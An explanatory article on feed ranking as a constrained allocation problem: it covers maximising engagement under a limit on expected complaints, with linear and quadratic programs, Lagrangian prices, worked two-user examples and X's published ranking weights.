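# Maximising engagement under a limit on complaints: feed recommendation as a constrained allocation problem

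## How a feed chooses what to show, and what it learns from users

A feed is the stream of items, such as posts, videos and advertisements, that a person sees on opening a social network, news app or video service. There are usually far more items than anyone will scroll through, so the company needs a rule for choosing which ones to show each user. Most large platforms choose mainly by predicted engagement, which is the chance that the user will click on, like, comment on or otherwise act on an item. But some items that attract clicks also annoy people, who then hide them, report them or mute whoever posted them.

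One way to handle this conflict is to treat the feed as an allocation problem. The system chooses the probability of showing each item to each user to maximise expected engagement while keeping the expected number of complaints under a fixed total. *Large scale multi-objective optimization* (Basu, Saha and Chatterjee, 2016), which grew out of work at LinkedIn, gives the clearest statement of the idea.

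### From a visit to a ranked list

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. According to Meta, Facebook's candidates are recent posts from the user's friends, groups and followed Pages, except any the company has flagged for breaking its rules. X (2026) lists two sources for its "For You" feed: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from the rest of the network that a search model matches to the user's past activity. X then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

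Models trained on past behaviour then estimate how likely the user is to respond to each remaining candidate in various ways. Facebook has over 100 such models, which draw on thousands of signals, such as how often the user interacts with a given friend. X uses one transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to estimate fifteen probabilities for each post. Eleven are for responses that X welcomes, such as a like, a reply, a repost and time spent on the post. The other four are for "not interested", a mute, a block and a report.

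X multiplies each of a post's fifteen probabilities by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. The weights on blocks, mutes and reports are negative, so a post that the user would probably complain about moves down. Facebook also combines its predictions into a single "relevance score". Both companies then make adjustments, for instance to avoid filling the screen with posts from one source. Facebook also inserts recommended posts and advertisements after it has scored the rest.

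Feeds usually sort items by score, but a system can also choose at random with calculated probabilities. *Constrained Optimization for Homepage Relevance* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that filled a single slot on a professional network's homepage with one of several promotional boxes, or widgets. For each visit, the system calculated a probability for every widget and then drew one. The complaint-limited model also chooses these serving probabilities.

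Finally, the item appears on the screen. Each showing is called an impression, and the system logs it along with what the user did next, even if the user did nothing. Later versions of the models train on those logs.

The logs contain responses only to items that the earlier system showed. Because of this gap, Agarwal and colleagues picked widgets at random for a small share of traffic and trained their click model on the results. Complaint predictions have the same problem. If the earlier system hardly ever showed a certain kind of post to a certain group of users, the logs contain almost no evidence about whether those users would complain about it.

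### Engagement, retention and complaints

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as an action that a user takes on an item. The paper reports on a day-long workshop with people from seven major platforms and several universities. Its definition covers clicks, likes, comments and shares, as well as continuous measures such as watch time. It also covers downvotes, but a model that limits complaints has to keep negative responses separate and give them their own probability.

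Companies have a good commercial reason to rank by engagement. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order, and over the next three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

Retention means whether users keep coming back. Platforms measure it over weeks or longer, typically by counting how many people are active each day or month. Because it describes a user's relationship with the whole service, no single impression produces a retention event that a model could predict in the way it predicts a click. Companies therefore use different measures at different levels. The ranking formula uses predictions of clicks and similar actions as stand-ins for longer-term goals such as retention. Experiments lasting one or two weeks inform launch decisions. Teams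 may also have goals over six to twelve months, which the company checks by comparing users who received the new features with a group that did not. Measures near the top of the hierarchy include daily active users and revenue. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that company leaders would generally sacrifice a significant amount of engagement for a small gain in retention.

A complaint is any explicit negative response to an item. Platforms offer several kinds, which differ widely in how much effort they take and what the user gets in return. Most of the effects below come from Meta's and X's descriptions of their own feeds.

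| Complaint | What the user has to do | What changes for that user |
|---|---|---|
| Report or flag | Judge that the item breaks a rule, and usually pick a reason | Possibly nothing |
| Hide | Dismiss one item | The item goes away |
| "Not interested" or "show less" | Express a taste, with no accusation against anyone | Facebook temporarily lowers the score of that post and similar ones |
| Snooze | Pick a person, Page or group to do without for a while | Posts from that source stop for a time |
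| Mute | Name an account or a keyword | X removes matching posts before ranking |
| Block | Decide to cut off an account | X removes that account's posts before ranking |
| Unfollow or unsubscribe | Undo an earlier choice to follow a source | Posts no longer arrive through that subscription |

Most of these actions serve as both instructions and training data. When a user blocks an account, X filters it out and also uses the block to help the model predict which other accounts this user, or a similar one, would block. Cunningham and colleagues point out that filing a report, by contrast, does not necessarily affect what the same user sees in future. Reporting may therefore do the least for the user, even though it takes the most effort.

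The kinds of complaint also differ in how much they help with ranking. Meta sorts its predictions into three groups by how well they indicate whether a post will be valuable to the user. The top group includes the chance that someone will want to see more or less from a source, the second includes hides, snoozes and unsubscribes, and the third includes reports. Meta gives no reason for the order, but rarity is a plausible one, since a response that almost never happens gives little information about most posts. Meta also lowers posts that it expects to draw an angry reaction. An angry reaction is a borderline complaint, because people can be angry about the news in a post and still be glad they saw it.

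### Why one objective is not enough

Suppose that, for every user, one post has a 10% chance of being clicked and a 2% chance of being hidden, while a second post has an 8% chance of being clicked and a 0.1% chance of being hidden. Over a million impressions each, the first post would get 100,000 clicks and 20,000 hides, and the second would get 80,000 clicks and 1,000 hides. A feed that ranks by clicks alone will always show the first post. Even a perfectly accurate click model can't be used on its own to decide whether 20,000 extra clicks are worth 19,000 extra hides, because it predicts only clicks.

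Ranking by clicks can conflict with what a business values even when every response is welcome. On the homepage that Agarwal and colleagues studied, users clicked far more often on a widget inviting them to endorse a contact's skills than on one inviting them to import their address book. The business valued an import more because imports brought in new members and connections, but ranking by clicks would have filled the slot with the endorsement widget.

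There are two usual ways to balance clicks against hides. The first is a weighted sum, as in X's score. With a weight of 1 on clicks and −2 on hides, the first post in the example scores 0.06 and the second 0.078, so the system always shows the second. The second way is to set a limit, such as 5,000 hides per million impressions, and have the system look for the plan with the most clicks within that limit. Here it would show the first post in about 21% of impressions and the second in the rest, for roughly 84,000 clicks.

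Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019) note in *Feedback Shaping*, a LinkedIn paper about encouraging people to post, that maximising a weighted sum of readers' and creators' interests also solves a constrained problem, in which the system does its best for readers while guaranteeing creators a certain amount. With a weighted sum, the people setting up the system choose the exchange rate between clicks and hides and then find out how many hides result, whereas with a constraint they choose the number of hides and the calculation produces the exchange rate.

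This matters in practice because people are bad at stating exchange rates. Agarwal and colleagues first asked product managers and executives how much a click on each widget was worth relative to the others, but found it easier to get an answer when they asked how traffic should be divided among the widgets. Basu and colleagues make a similar case for constraints. A company specifies the range it wants for each objective, and the calculation finds the weights.

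### From counting clicks to limiting complaints

The constrained approach to recommendation grew out of work at Yahoo. In *Online Models for Content Optimization* (2008), Agarwal, Chen and colleagues described a system that chose articles for a major Yahoo portal from a pool that editors kept refreshing. Success was measured in clicks, and the system brought in significantly more than the editors' own selections had.

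Three years later, some of the same researchers argued that the time a user spends after a click and the revenue that follows matter as well as the click itself. In *Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues (2011) put these quantities into a constrained optimisation and measured how much of one a portal gives up to gain another. But their method divided users into a few non-overlapping segments and could not tailor its plan to individuals within a segment.

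The follow-up, *Personalized click shaping through lagrangian duality for online recommendation* (2012), removed that restriction. It gives each constraint that applies across all users a weight, called a multiplier. Because there are few multipliers, the system can calculate them in advance and use them to work out each user's serving probabilities when that user arrives. In tests on recorded data from Yahoo's front page, without live users, personalised plans clearly outperformed segmented ones and balanced the competing objectives just as well.

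The 2015 homepage paper added a test on live users. The site's old system chose widgets by a hand-made order of priority, while the new one maximised clicks and guaranteed each widget a minimum number of impressions, clicks or both. In a test on active users in March 2014, the version with minimums for both raised the overall click rate by 51% over the old rules. But the new system did not meet every guarantee. One widget received 61% fewer clicks than before, partly because it often had no content to display, which the optimisation had not allowed for. The site still went on to use the method for all its traffic.

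In the version of that test that guaranteed impressions only, the widget with the largest guarantee got its impressions, but its click rate fell by 13%. Agarwal and colleagues found that the program was showing this widget mainly to people who seldom clicked on anything and keeping a more popular widget for people who clicked more often, which met the guarantee with the least loss of engagement. Adding a minimum number of clicks fixed the problem, and the widget's click rate ended up 24% above its old level. An optimiser can be expected to treat a limit on complaints the same way, meeting it wherever that reduces engagement least.

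The 2015 system set minimums for things the business wanted more of. The paper describing it mentioned negative responses, such as closing a widget, only as a possible extension. For Basu and colleagues, including Chatterjee, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, the basic problem is to maximise engagement while keeping expected complaints within a limit. They also added limits for individual users, such as no more than three advertisements a day, and methods for solving much larger problems and estimating the multipliers more stably.

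The 2016 paper does not establish how LinkedIn's feed worked. It uses the feed problem as a model to explain its method, and at the end lists the newsfeed among applications that could benefit. Its experiment on complaints concerns email and has a different objective, which is to send as few emails as possible while keeping complaints below one threshold and page views above another. LinkedIn certainly used related methods. Basu and colleagues report building and deploying constrained optimisation for various applications inside the company, and in 2019 Tu and colleagues described adding a term for creators to a feed-ranking function that already balanced several objectives. Neither paper shows that the feed itself ran under a fixed limit on complaints.

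## The allocation model: serving probabilities and a total limit on complaints

In the simplest version of the model, each user makes one visit and sees one item. For every user u and item i, the system already has two predictions about what the user will do if shown the item. The engagement probability p_ui is the chance that the user will act on it, and the complaint probability r_ui is the chance that the user will complain about it. The system chooses the serving probability x_ui, the chance that it shows item i to user u. Basu and colleagues write this choice as a linear program, a problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums of the unknowns.

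| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | Σ x_ui p_ui, over all users and items | Expected engagement |
| Subject to | Σ x_ui r_ui ≤ R, over all users and items | Expected complaints stay within the complaint limit, R |
| | 0 ≤ x_ui ≤ 1, for every user and item | Each x_ui is a probability |
| | Σ x_ui = 1 over all items, for every user | Every user sees exactly one item |

The product x_ui p_ui is the chance that the system shows item i to user u and the user then engages with it. Their sum over all users and items is the expected number of engagements, and the same sum with r_ui in place of p_ui is the expected number of complaints. R limits the expected complaints from the whole population, so the system can allow more from some users than from others.

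### Why the model uses probabilities

If every x_ui had to be 0 or 1, the system would pick one item for each user under a shared limit. This is called the multiple-choice knapsack problem, after the task of filling a bag with the most valuable load it can carry. The complaint probabilities are the weights, the engagement probabilities are the values, and R is the most weight the bag can hold.

The number of possible plans doubles with each user who has two items to choose from, so 20 such users have more than a million possible plans. The problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items* (Pawlewicz, 2026) gives a fast method for cases where the weights are whole numbers in a narrow range. Its running time depends on the fourth power of the largest difference in weight between the options for any one choice. If a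 feed rounded its complaint probabilities to thousandths, a difference of 0.025 would count as 25, and the fourth power of 25 is about 390,000. If it rounded them to millionths, the same difference would count as 25,000, whose fourth power has 18 digits.

Letting x_ui take any value between 0 and 1 removes this difficulty. The sums stay the same, but the system can now move gradually between plans, and standard methods can solve the resulting linear program in polynomial time.

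An x_ui of 0.2 means that the system makes a random draw at each visit and shows the user the item on one visit in five, on average. The widget system of Agarwal and colleagues worked this way, but drawing afresh at every visit doesn't suit every product. *LORE*, a paper on recommending offers to subscribers of an online service, rejects the approach because people usually accept an offer only after a few visits, so they need to see the same one several times. A system could instead draw once for each user and keep the result. Among 100,000 users with identical predictions, it would then show the item to a fixed group of 20,000, and expected engagement and complaints would be the same.

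The share of impressions an item gets can also differ from the plan. When Agarwal and colleagues tested one of their plans on recorded visits, one widget got exactly its target of 20% of impressions, but with live users it got 12.8%. They attributed the gap partly to approximations in their calculation and partly to a rule the optimisation hadn't accounted for, which stopped showing a widget to anyone who had recently seen it too often.

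### An example with two users

Suppose there are two users, A and B, and two items.

| User | Item | Engagement probability | Complaint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| A | 2 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.030 |
| B | 2 | 0.22 | 0.005 |

Without a limit, the system shows item 1 to both users, because each is more likely to engage with it. Expected engagement is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, and expected complaints are 0.020 + 0.030 = 0.050.

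With R at 0.030, the system has to avoid 0.020 expected complaints, which it can do by showing item 2 more often to A, B or both. Switching A completely to item 2 would give up 0.10 engagement to avoid 0.016 complaints, or 6.25 units of engagement per complaint avoided. Switching B completely would give up 0.03 engagement to avoid 0.025 complaints, or only 1.2 units per complaint, so the system should start with B.

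A complete switch for B would avoid more complaints than necessary. The system needs only 0.020 ÷ 0.025 = 0.8 of it, so B sees item 2 with probability 0.8 and item 1 with probability 0.2, while A keeps item 1. The totals are then:

- Complaints: 0.020 + (0.2 × 0.030) + (0.8 × 0.005) = 0.030
- Engagement: 0.30 + (0.2 × 0.25) + (0.8 × 0.22) = 0.526

Complaints have fallen by 40% and engagement by about 4%. Starting with A would have reduced engagement much more. Even after switching A completely, the system would still have had to show B item 2 on 16% of visits, and engagement would have dropped to about 0.445.

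The system switches B first because B is more likely than A to complain about item 1 and because B's chance of engaging with item 2 is high enough. If that chance were 0.05 instead of 0.22, switching B would lose 8 units of engagement per complaint avoided, and the system would start with A.

The limit applies to the expected number of complaints, and the actual number will vary. With 100,000 users like A and 100,000 like B, the same plan would lead to 3,000 complaints on average. If users respond independently, the actual number would usually be within about 110 of that, and it would exceed 3,000 about half the time.

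### The trade-off curve

Solving the program for every possible value of R gives the trade-off curve, which shows the highest engagement possible under each limit. In the example, the curve starts at R = 0.009 with engagement of 0.42, where both users see only item 2. It rises in a straight line to 0.52 at R = 0.025, where A sees only item 1. It then rises much more gently, again in a straight line, to 0.55 at R = 0.050, where B also sees only item 1, and is flat after that.

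A limit below 0.009 is infeasible, because every user has to see something and no plan causes fewer complaints than showing item 2 to both. A limit between 0.009 and 0.050 is binding, because the plan with the most engagement would exceed it. A limit of 0.050 or above has no effect, because the system can show each user the item they are most likely to engage with and still meet it.

Some limits are infeasible only because the feed has to fill the slot. If it could leave the slot empty, showing nothing would count as an extra item with no engagement and no complaints, and the feed could meet any limit of zero or more. Pawlewicz uses a dummy item of this kind to convert between the two versions of the knapsack problem.

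The curve gets flatter as R grows because the system starts from the plan with the fewest complaints and first makes the swaps that add the most engagement per extra complaint. In the example, it moves A to item 1, which adds 6.25 units per complaint. Once A has moved completely, it moves B, which adds 1.2 units per complaint. No other order does better, because if a plan used some of its allowance on B while A could still move, shifting some of that allowance to A would raise engagement without adding complaints. The slope at any point is the complaint price, which is the engagement the system gives up to avoid one more expected complaint.

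The same curve appears in problems unrelated to feeds. *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies how to assign people to treatments on a fixed budget when treatments differ in cost and help some people more than others. In its simulated example, the curve for one treatment goes flat once spending reaches 0.3 per person, because everyone expected to benefit is already getting it.

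When there are more than two items to choose from for each user, the best plan can exclude some that look reasonable. Suppose A could also see a third item, with an engagement probability of 0.22 and a complaint probability of 0.010, both between those of items 1 and 2. Showing A item 1 with probability 0.375 and item 2 with probability 0.625 gives the same complaint probability and a higher engagement probability, 0.2375. The best plan therefore never includes the third item, whatever the limit. Without randomisation, the best plan would sometimes include it. With R at 0.015, for instance, that plan would show A the third item and B item 2.

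### Why only one user needs a random draw

At R = 0.030 the system chooses at random for B but not for A. With any number of users, it chooses at random for at most one of them, because it makes swaps in order of engagement per complaint until it reaches the limit, and only the last swap can be left partly done.

Counting the constraints gives the same answer. If a linear program of this kind has a solution, it has a best one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints, not counting the requirement that each x_ui lies between 0 and 1. With N users, there are N constraints requiring each user's probabilities to sum to 1, plus the complaint limit, so at most N + 1 serving probabilities are above zero in that solution. Each user needs at least one, so at most one user can have two. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same argument for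 a system that moves between states and takes an action in each one, and finds that the best policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

In LinkedIn's 2019 patent on the method, Basu and colleagues use the example of a network with 100 million accounts. With a single complaint limit, at most one of those accounts would need a random draw. Ties can produce equally good plans that randomise more accounts, but there is always a best plan that randomises no more than one.

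Probabilities make the problem much easier to solve, but the final plan could do without them and lose almost no engagement. In the two-user example, always showing B item 2 would lower engagement from 0.526 to 0.52 and leave 0.005 of the limit unused. With 100 million users, the total loss would still be less than one expected engagement. Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, finds something similar for a problem with two constraints, such as choosing whom to train with a fixed budget and a minimum number of people to reach. The gap between the best plan with fractions and the best plan without them stays bounded as the population grows, so the loss per person shrinks towards zero.

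In practice, Basu and colleagues add a small quadratic term to the objective, which can give many more users fractional probabilities.

### How a total differs from a rate or a ban

A company could also limit complaints per impression, or ban any item whose complaint probability is above some threshold. When each user makes one visit and sees one item, a per-impression limit is equivalent to a limit on the total. The example has two impressions, so a total limit of 0.030 complaints is the same as a limit of 0.015 per impression.

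The two rules give different results when the number of impressions changes. Suppose A and B each visit twice, with the same predictions each time, and the company keeps its existing rule.

| Rule | How often A sees item 1 | How often B sees item 1 | Expected engagement | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of at most 0.030 | 37.5% of visits | Never | 0.915 | 0.030 |
| At most 0.015 per impression | Every visit | 20% of visits | 1.052 | 0.060 |
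| No item with a complaint probability above 0.015 | Never | Never | 0.840 | 0.018 |

With a fixed total, complaints per visit have to fall as people use the feed more. A company whose traffic doubles would have to raise R or accept less engagement per visit. If the limit were a fixed rate instead, each visit would look the same as before and total complaints would double.

A limit on the complaint rate can also be diluted if the system can affect how many items people see. Suppose each user again makes one visit, and the system adds one bland post with a complaint probability of 0.001. At a rate of 0.015, three impressions allow 0.045 expected complaints. The bland post uses 0.001, which leaves 0.044 for the original two impressions, up from 0.030. The system can then show B item 1 with probability 0.76 instead of 0.2. Under a fixed total, the bland post would use a little of the limit,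 so B would see item 1 slightly less often.

A ban applies to each pairing of user and item separately. In the example, it stops A from seeing item 1 even though A likes it much more than item 2 and total complaints would be well within the limit of 0.030. It also doesn't limit the total, since any number of items with complaint probabilities of 0.014 would pass. But a ban does protect individual users. With only a limit on the total, the best plan could include an item that one user has a 50% chance of complaining about, as long as that user was likely enough to engage with it. A company can easily use both by removing the pairings above the threshold and then solving the linear program for the rest.

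### Feeds with several slots

A real feed shows many items at once, and where an item appears can affect how people respond to it. Basu, Chatterjee and Saha (2016), in *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations*, extend the model by giving each quantity a slot number, k. The serving probability x_uik is now the chance that user u sees item i in slot k, and p_uik is the chance that the user engages with it there. Their main example sets minimums for revenue and for impressions of certain items, but they note that the same structure works for complaints about emails and for dismissals of suggested contacts. With a complaint limit, the program becomes:

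| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | Σ x_uik p_uik, over all users, items and slots | Expected engagement |
| Subject to | Σ x_uik r_uik ≤ R, over all users, items and slots | Expected complaints stay within the limit |
| | 0 ≤ x_uik ≤ 1, for every user, item and slot | Each x_uik is a probability |
| | Σ x_uik = 1 over all items, for every user and slot | Every slot contains one item |
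| | Σ x_uik ≤ 1 over all slots, for every user and item | The chance that an item appears somewhere in the feed is at most 1 |

This is still a linear program. With one complaint limit, some best plan again randomises the feed of at most one user, choosing between two complete feeds. But the version with the quadratic term can produce fractional probabilities for many users, and the system then has to turn a table of probabilities into a feed without repeating an item.

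Basu and colleagues fill the feed by drawing an item for each slot in turn and drawing again if the item is already in the feed. This doesn't always keep to the planned probabilities, although they write that it does. For example, a plan for a feed with two slots might put a photo or a video in slot 1 and the same photo or an advertisement in slot 2, each with probability one half. The photo should then appear in one slot or the other on every visit. But when slot 1 gets the photo, redrawing forces the advertisement into slot 2, and when slot 1 gets the video, slot 2 still gets the advertisement half the time. The advertisement therefore ends up in slot 2 on 75% of visits instead of 50%. If its complaint probability there is 0.030 and the photo's is 0.004, slot 2 produces 0.0235 expected complaints per visit, 38% more than the planned 0.017.

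The solution is to draw a complete feed at once. In this case the system should show the photo followed by the advertisement half the time, and the video followed by the photo the other half. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) finds such mixtures with a general method called the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition, which breaks a table of probabilities for every item and position into a weighted set of complete rankings. Drawing one ranking according to the weights reproduces every probability in the table. For ten items, the set needs at most 82 rankings. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends the method to cases with fewer slots than items, as is usual in a feed.

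### Assumptions about how users respond

Adding up complaints across slots gives the right total only if a user's response to one item doesn't depend on what else is in the feed, and in practice it often does. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations*, a LinkedIn patent application by Chatterjee, Saha and Basu (2018), gives the example of two political news articles that are both highly relevant to a user. If they appear close together, the user may read only one, and the other slot would be better used for something else. The application also covers interactions that affect complaints. If two similar posts each had a complaint probability of 0.004 alone, but the second had one of 0.010 when it followed the first, showing both in that order would lead to 0.014 expected complaints, while the linear program would count only 0.008.

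To deal with this, the multi-slot paper makes each item's engagement and complaint probabilities depend on the serving probabilities of the other items. The sums then contain products of serving probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear, and problems of this general type are NP-hard. Basu and colleagues therefore approximate the curved complaint limit with many linear ones.

They also report a simulation in which ignoring interactions produced an average relative error of about 600 million. This figure is not useful for understanding real feeds. In the simulated problem, every serving probability can be zero, and the resulting empty feed gets the best possible score, which is also zero. Calculating the relative error therefore means dividing by zero, or by whatever tiny number the solver returns instead.

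Interactions can also occur between visits and between users. LinkedIn capped how often a person saw the same widget because people tire of repetition, but the basic model assigns the same probabilities to the tenth showing of an item as to the first. The model also doesn't account for A sharing item 1 with B, which could change how B responds to it in the feed.

The model treats p_ui and r_ui as known, but a real system has only estimates of them. If B's true chance of complaining about item 1 were 0.040 instead of 0.030, the plan for R = 0.030 would produce 0.032 expected complaints.

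## The price of a complaint, and how a limit differs from a fixed penalty

In the two-user example, the system found the best plan by comparing how much engagement each possible switch would lose per complaint avoided. In a large feed, the system can't compare all possible switches each time someone opens the app. Lagrangian duality, a standard method in optimisation, avoids this comparison by putting a price on complaints. Given this price, the system can choose each user's items without looking at anyone else's.

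### From a limit to a score

The method removes the limit and charges the plan for its complaints instead. Each expected complaint above R costs μ units of engagement, and each one below R earns the same amount back. This gives a new objective, the Lagrangian:

L = Σ x_ui p_ui − μ (Σ x_ui r_ui − R)

Grouping the terms that contain x_ui gives:

L = Σ x_ui (p_ui − μ r_ui) + μR

The last term, μR, is the same for every plan. The rest is a sum of separate terms, one for each user, so for a given μ the system can maximise it one user at a time. It calculates p_ui − μ r_ui for each item and shows the user the item with the highest score.

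What remains is to find the right μ. A higher price makes complaints count for more, so expected complaints fall or stay the same as μ rises. In the two-user example there are only three possible results, apart from ties:

| Price (μ) | A sees | B sees | Expected complaints | Expected engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | Item 1 | Item 1 | 0.050 | 0.55 |
| Between 1.2 and 6.25 | Item 1 | Item 2 | 0.025 | 0.52 |
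| Above 6.25 | Item 2 | Item 2 | 0.009 | 0.42 |

With R at 0.030, the plan has to fall between the first two rows, so the price is 1.2. At that price, B's items tie at 0.214, because item 1 scores 0.25 − (1.2 × 0.030) and item 2 scores 0.22 − (1.2 × 0.005). A's items score 0.276 and 0.195, so A keeps item 1.

With R at 0.020, the plan falls between the last two rows and the price is 6.25. At that price, A's items tie at 0.175, while B's item 2 leads item 1 by 0.189 to 0.063. The best plan shows A item 1 on about 69% of visits and always shows B item 2. Each of the two prices is the slope of the trade-off curve at its limit.

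The Lagrangian also proves that no better plan exists. At a price of 1.2, the highest scores are 0.276 for A and 0.214 for B, and μR is 0.036, so no plan can make L larger than 0.526. For any plan within the limit, L is at least as large as the plan's expected engagement, because L adds μ times the unused part of the limit to that engagement. So no plan within the limit can have expected engagement above 0.526, which the plan from the previous section achieves.

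### When the price is zero

At the best plan, either the price is zero or the plan uses the whole limit. This rule is called complementary slackness:

μ × (R − Σ x_ui r_ui) = 0

If the best plan leaves part of the limit unused, raising the limit slightly wouldn't increase engagement, so the price of a complaint is zero. It follows that when the price is above zero, the best plan uses the whole limit. In the example, the price is zero for any limit above 0.050.

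The correct price isn't always unique. At R = 0.025, where A sees only item 1 and B sees only item 2, any price from 1.2 to 6.25 makes this plan optimal. Slightly loosening the limit would gain 1.2 units of engagement per additional complaint allowed, and slightly tightening it would lose 6.25 units per complaint removed.

### Why the 2016 paper adds a squared term

The price alone doesn't determine the whole plan. At a price of 1.2, B's two items have the same score, so the scores don't show that B should see item 2 on 80% of visits. With 100,000 users like A and 100,000 like B, the limit would be 3,000 complaints. Always choosing item 1 in a tie would cause 5,000 on average, and always choosing item 2 would cause 2,500. Small errors in the price have the same effect, because every B sees item 1 at 1.19 and item 2 at 1.21.

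This matters less when users differ from one another, because a small error then changes the plan only for users whose best two items nearly tie. But the company will usually have to estimate the price from a sample of users, so some error is likely. Basu and colleagues rule out linear programs for this method because they provide no way to convert prices back into serving probabilities. They solve a quadratic program instead, with the same constraints and this objective:

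Maximise Σ x_ui p_ui − (γ/2) Σ (x_ui − q_ui)²

Here q_ui is the serving probability in an existing plan that the company doesn't want to move too far from. In one example in the paper, the existing plan always shows the most engaging item, so q_ui is 1 for that item and 0 for the rest. The constant γ sets the weight of the penalty for departing from that plan. Because the distance is squared, a small departure adds very little penalty and each further step adds more. The system therefore tends to depart only partly from the existing plan, and there is only one best plan.

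To find that plan, the method adds a second multiplier, ν_u, for the rule that each user's probabilities must sum to 1. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to x_ui to zero gives:

x_ui = q_ui + (p_ui − μ r_ui − ν_u) / γ

The system replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Between those values, the serving probability rises in a straight line with the item's score, so the function is called clipped linear. The system can calculate ν_u when the user arrives, so it doesn't have to store it. It sorts the user's items by p_ui + γq_ui − μ r_ui and finds the value of ν_u that makes the clipped probabilities add up to the required total. An item higher in this order never gets a lower probability than one below it.

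### How the squared term changes the price

Suppose γ is 0.05 and the existing plan shows both users item 1, the more engaging item for each. Let s be the probability of showing B item 2. Each of B's two serving probabilities then differs from the existing plan by s, so the squared distance is 2s² and the penalty is (0.05/2) × 2s² = 0.05s².

With R at 0.030, s again has to be 0.8 if only B moves. At that point, the costs and benefits of raising s a little further, per unit of s, are:

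- Engagement lost: 0.25 − 0.22 = 0.03
- Extra distance penalty: 2 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.08
- Complaints avoided: 0.030 − 0.005 = 0.025

The price is therefore (0.03 + 0.08) ÷ 0.025 = 4.4. Moving A would lower the objective by at least 6.25 per complaint avoided, so A stays on item 1. The clipped formula gives the same answer. With μ at 4.4, B's ν_u is 0.158, and the probability of item 2 is (0.22 − 0.022 − 0.158) ÷ 0.05 = 0.8.

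The price has risen from 1.2 to 4.4, but the plan and its engagement haven't changed. Of the new price, 1.2 is lost engagement and 3.2 is the penalty for moving further from the existing plan. Reading 4.4 as the engagement lost per complaint would overstate the loss almost fourfold. In the quadratic program, μ is still the right number for calculating the plan, but it is no longer purely the price of a complaint.

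In return, small errors in μ have much less effect on the number of complaints. With 100,000 users of each type, a price of 4.3 would lead to about 3,060 expected complaints and a price of 4.5 to about 2,940.

A smaller γ makes the plan more sensitive to errors, while a larger one loses engagement. With γ at 0.001, the price would be 1.264, close to the linear program's, but an error of only 0.01 would change B's chance of seeing item 2 by 12.5 percentage points. With γ at 0.2, the plan would be much less sensitive to errors but would lose engagement without reducing complaints. It would show item 2 to A on 22% of visits and to B on 66%, lowering expected engagement from 0.526 to 0.508. The squared term penalises moving B a long way more than moving both users a little, even though switching B loses far less engagement than switching A.

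### The same plan today, different plans tomorrow

A feed with a fixed penalty uses the same kind of score, p_ui − w r_ui, with a weight w that people choose. At any one moment a penalty and a limit can produce the same plan. In the linear version of the example, a penalty of 2 and a limit of 0.025 both show A item 1 and B item 2.

A limit and a fixed penalty have different effects when the probabilities change. In one case, every complaint probability doubles, perhaps because an election has made everyone more irritable. In another, complaint probabilities stay the same, but a more tempting headline for item 1 raises B's chance of engaging with it from 0.25 to 0.30.

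| | Complaints with a penalty of 2 | Engagement with a penalty of 2 | Complaints with a limit of 0.025 | Engagement with a limit of 0.025 | Lowest price that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | 0.025 | 0.520 | 0.025 | 0.520 | 1.2 |
| Complaint probabilities double | 0.050 | 0.520 | 0.025 | 0.442 | 3.125 |
| B's engagement with item 1 rises to 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.520 | 3.2 |

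Complaints double under the penalty in both cases. The headline case is more worrying for users, because B is exactly as likely to complain about item 1 as before. Only the item's clicks have increased, and at a price of 2 the extra clicks outweigh the complaints. Under the limit, the price rises until B goes back to item 2.

Economists compare taxes and caps on pollution in the same way. A tax sets the cost of each tonne but not the number of tonnes, and a cap does the reverse. Like a cap, a complaint limit fixes the number of complaints allowed but not how much engagement is lost to meet it. In the first case in the table, the limit reduced engagement by 15%. If complaint probabilities doubled again, even showing both users item 2 would cause 0.036 expected complaints. No plan could then meet the limit, whereas there is always a feasible plan under a penalty.

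A limit also stops having any effect when content improves. If every complaint probability fell by 60%, showing both users item 1 would cause 0.020 expected complaints, which is below the limit of 0.025, so the price would be zero. B would still see item 1 even if the chance of engaging with item 2 were 0.249 instead of 0.22, although item 1 would be six times as likely to cause a complaint. With a fixed penalty of 2, B would see item 2 instead. A company could get some of the benefits of both by calculating the price from a limit but keeping it between a minimum and a maximum. It would then have to accept more complaints than the limit allows whenever the price reached the maximum.

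This assumes that the company keeps recalculating the price. In the method Basu and colleagues describe, the company calculates μ in advance and applies it to each user who visits. Until the next calculation, the feed runs on a fixed penalty. If the company updated the price once a month, a tempting new style of headline could push complaints over the limit for weeks.

### X's published weights

X's "For You" feed is a detailed current example of the penalty approach. When X released its code in January 2026, it showed the weighted sum but not the weights, as PPC Land (2026) pointed out. A much larger release in August included them, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates the release to 13 August and lists these weights, among others:

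| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying a link to the post | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

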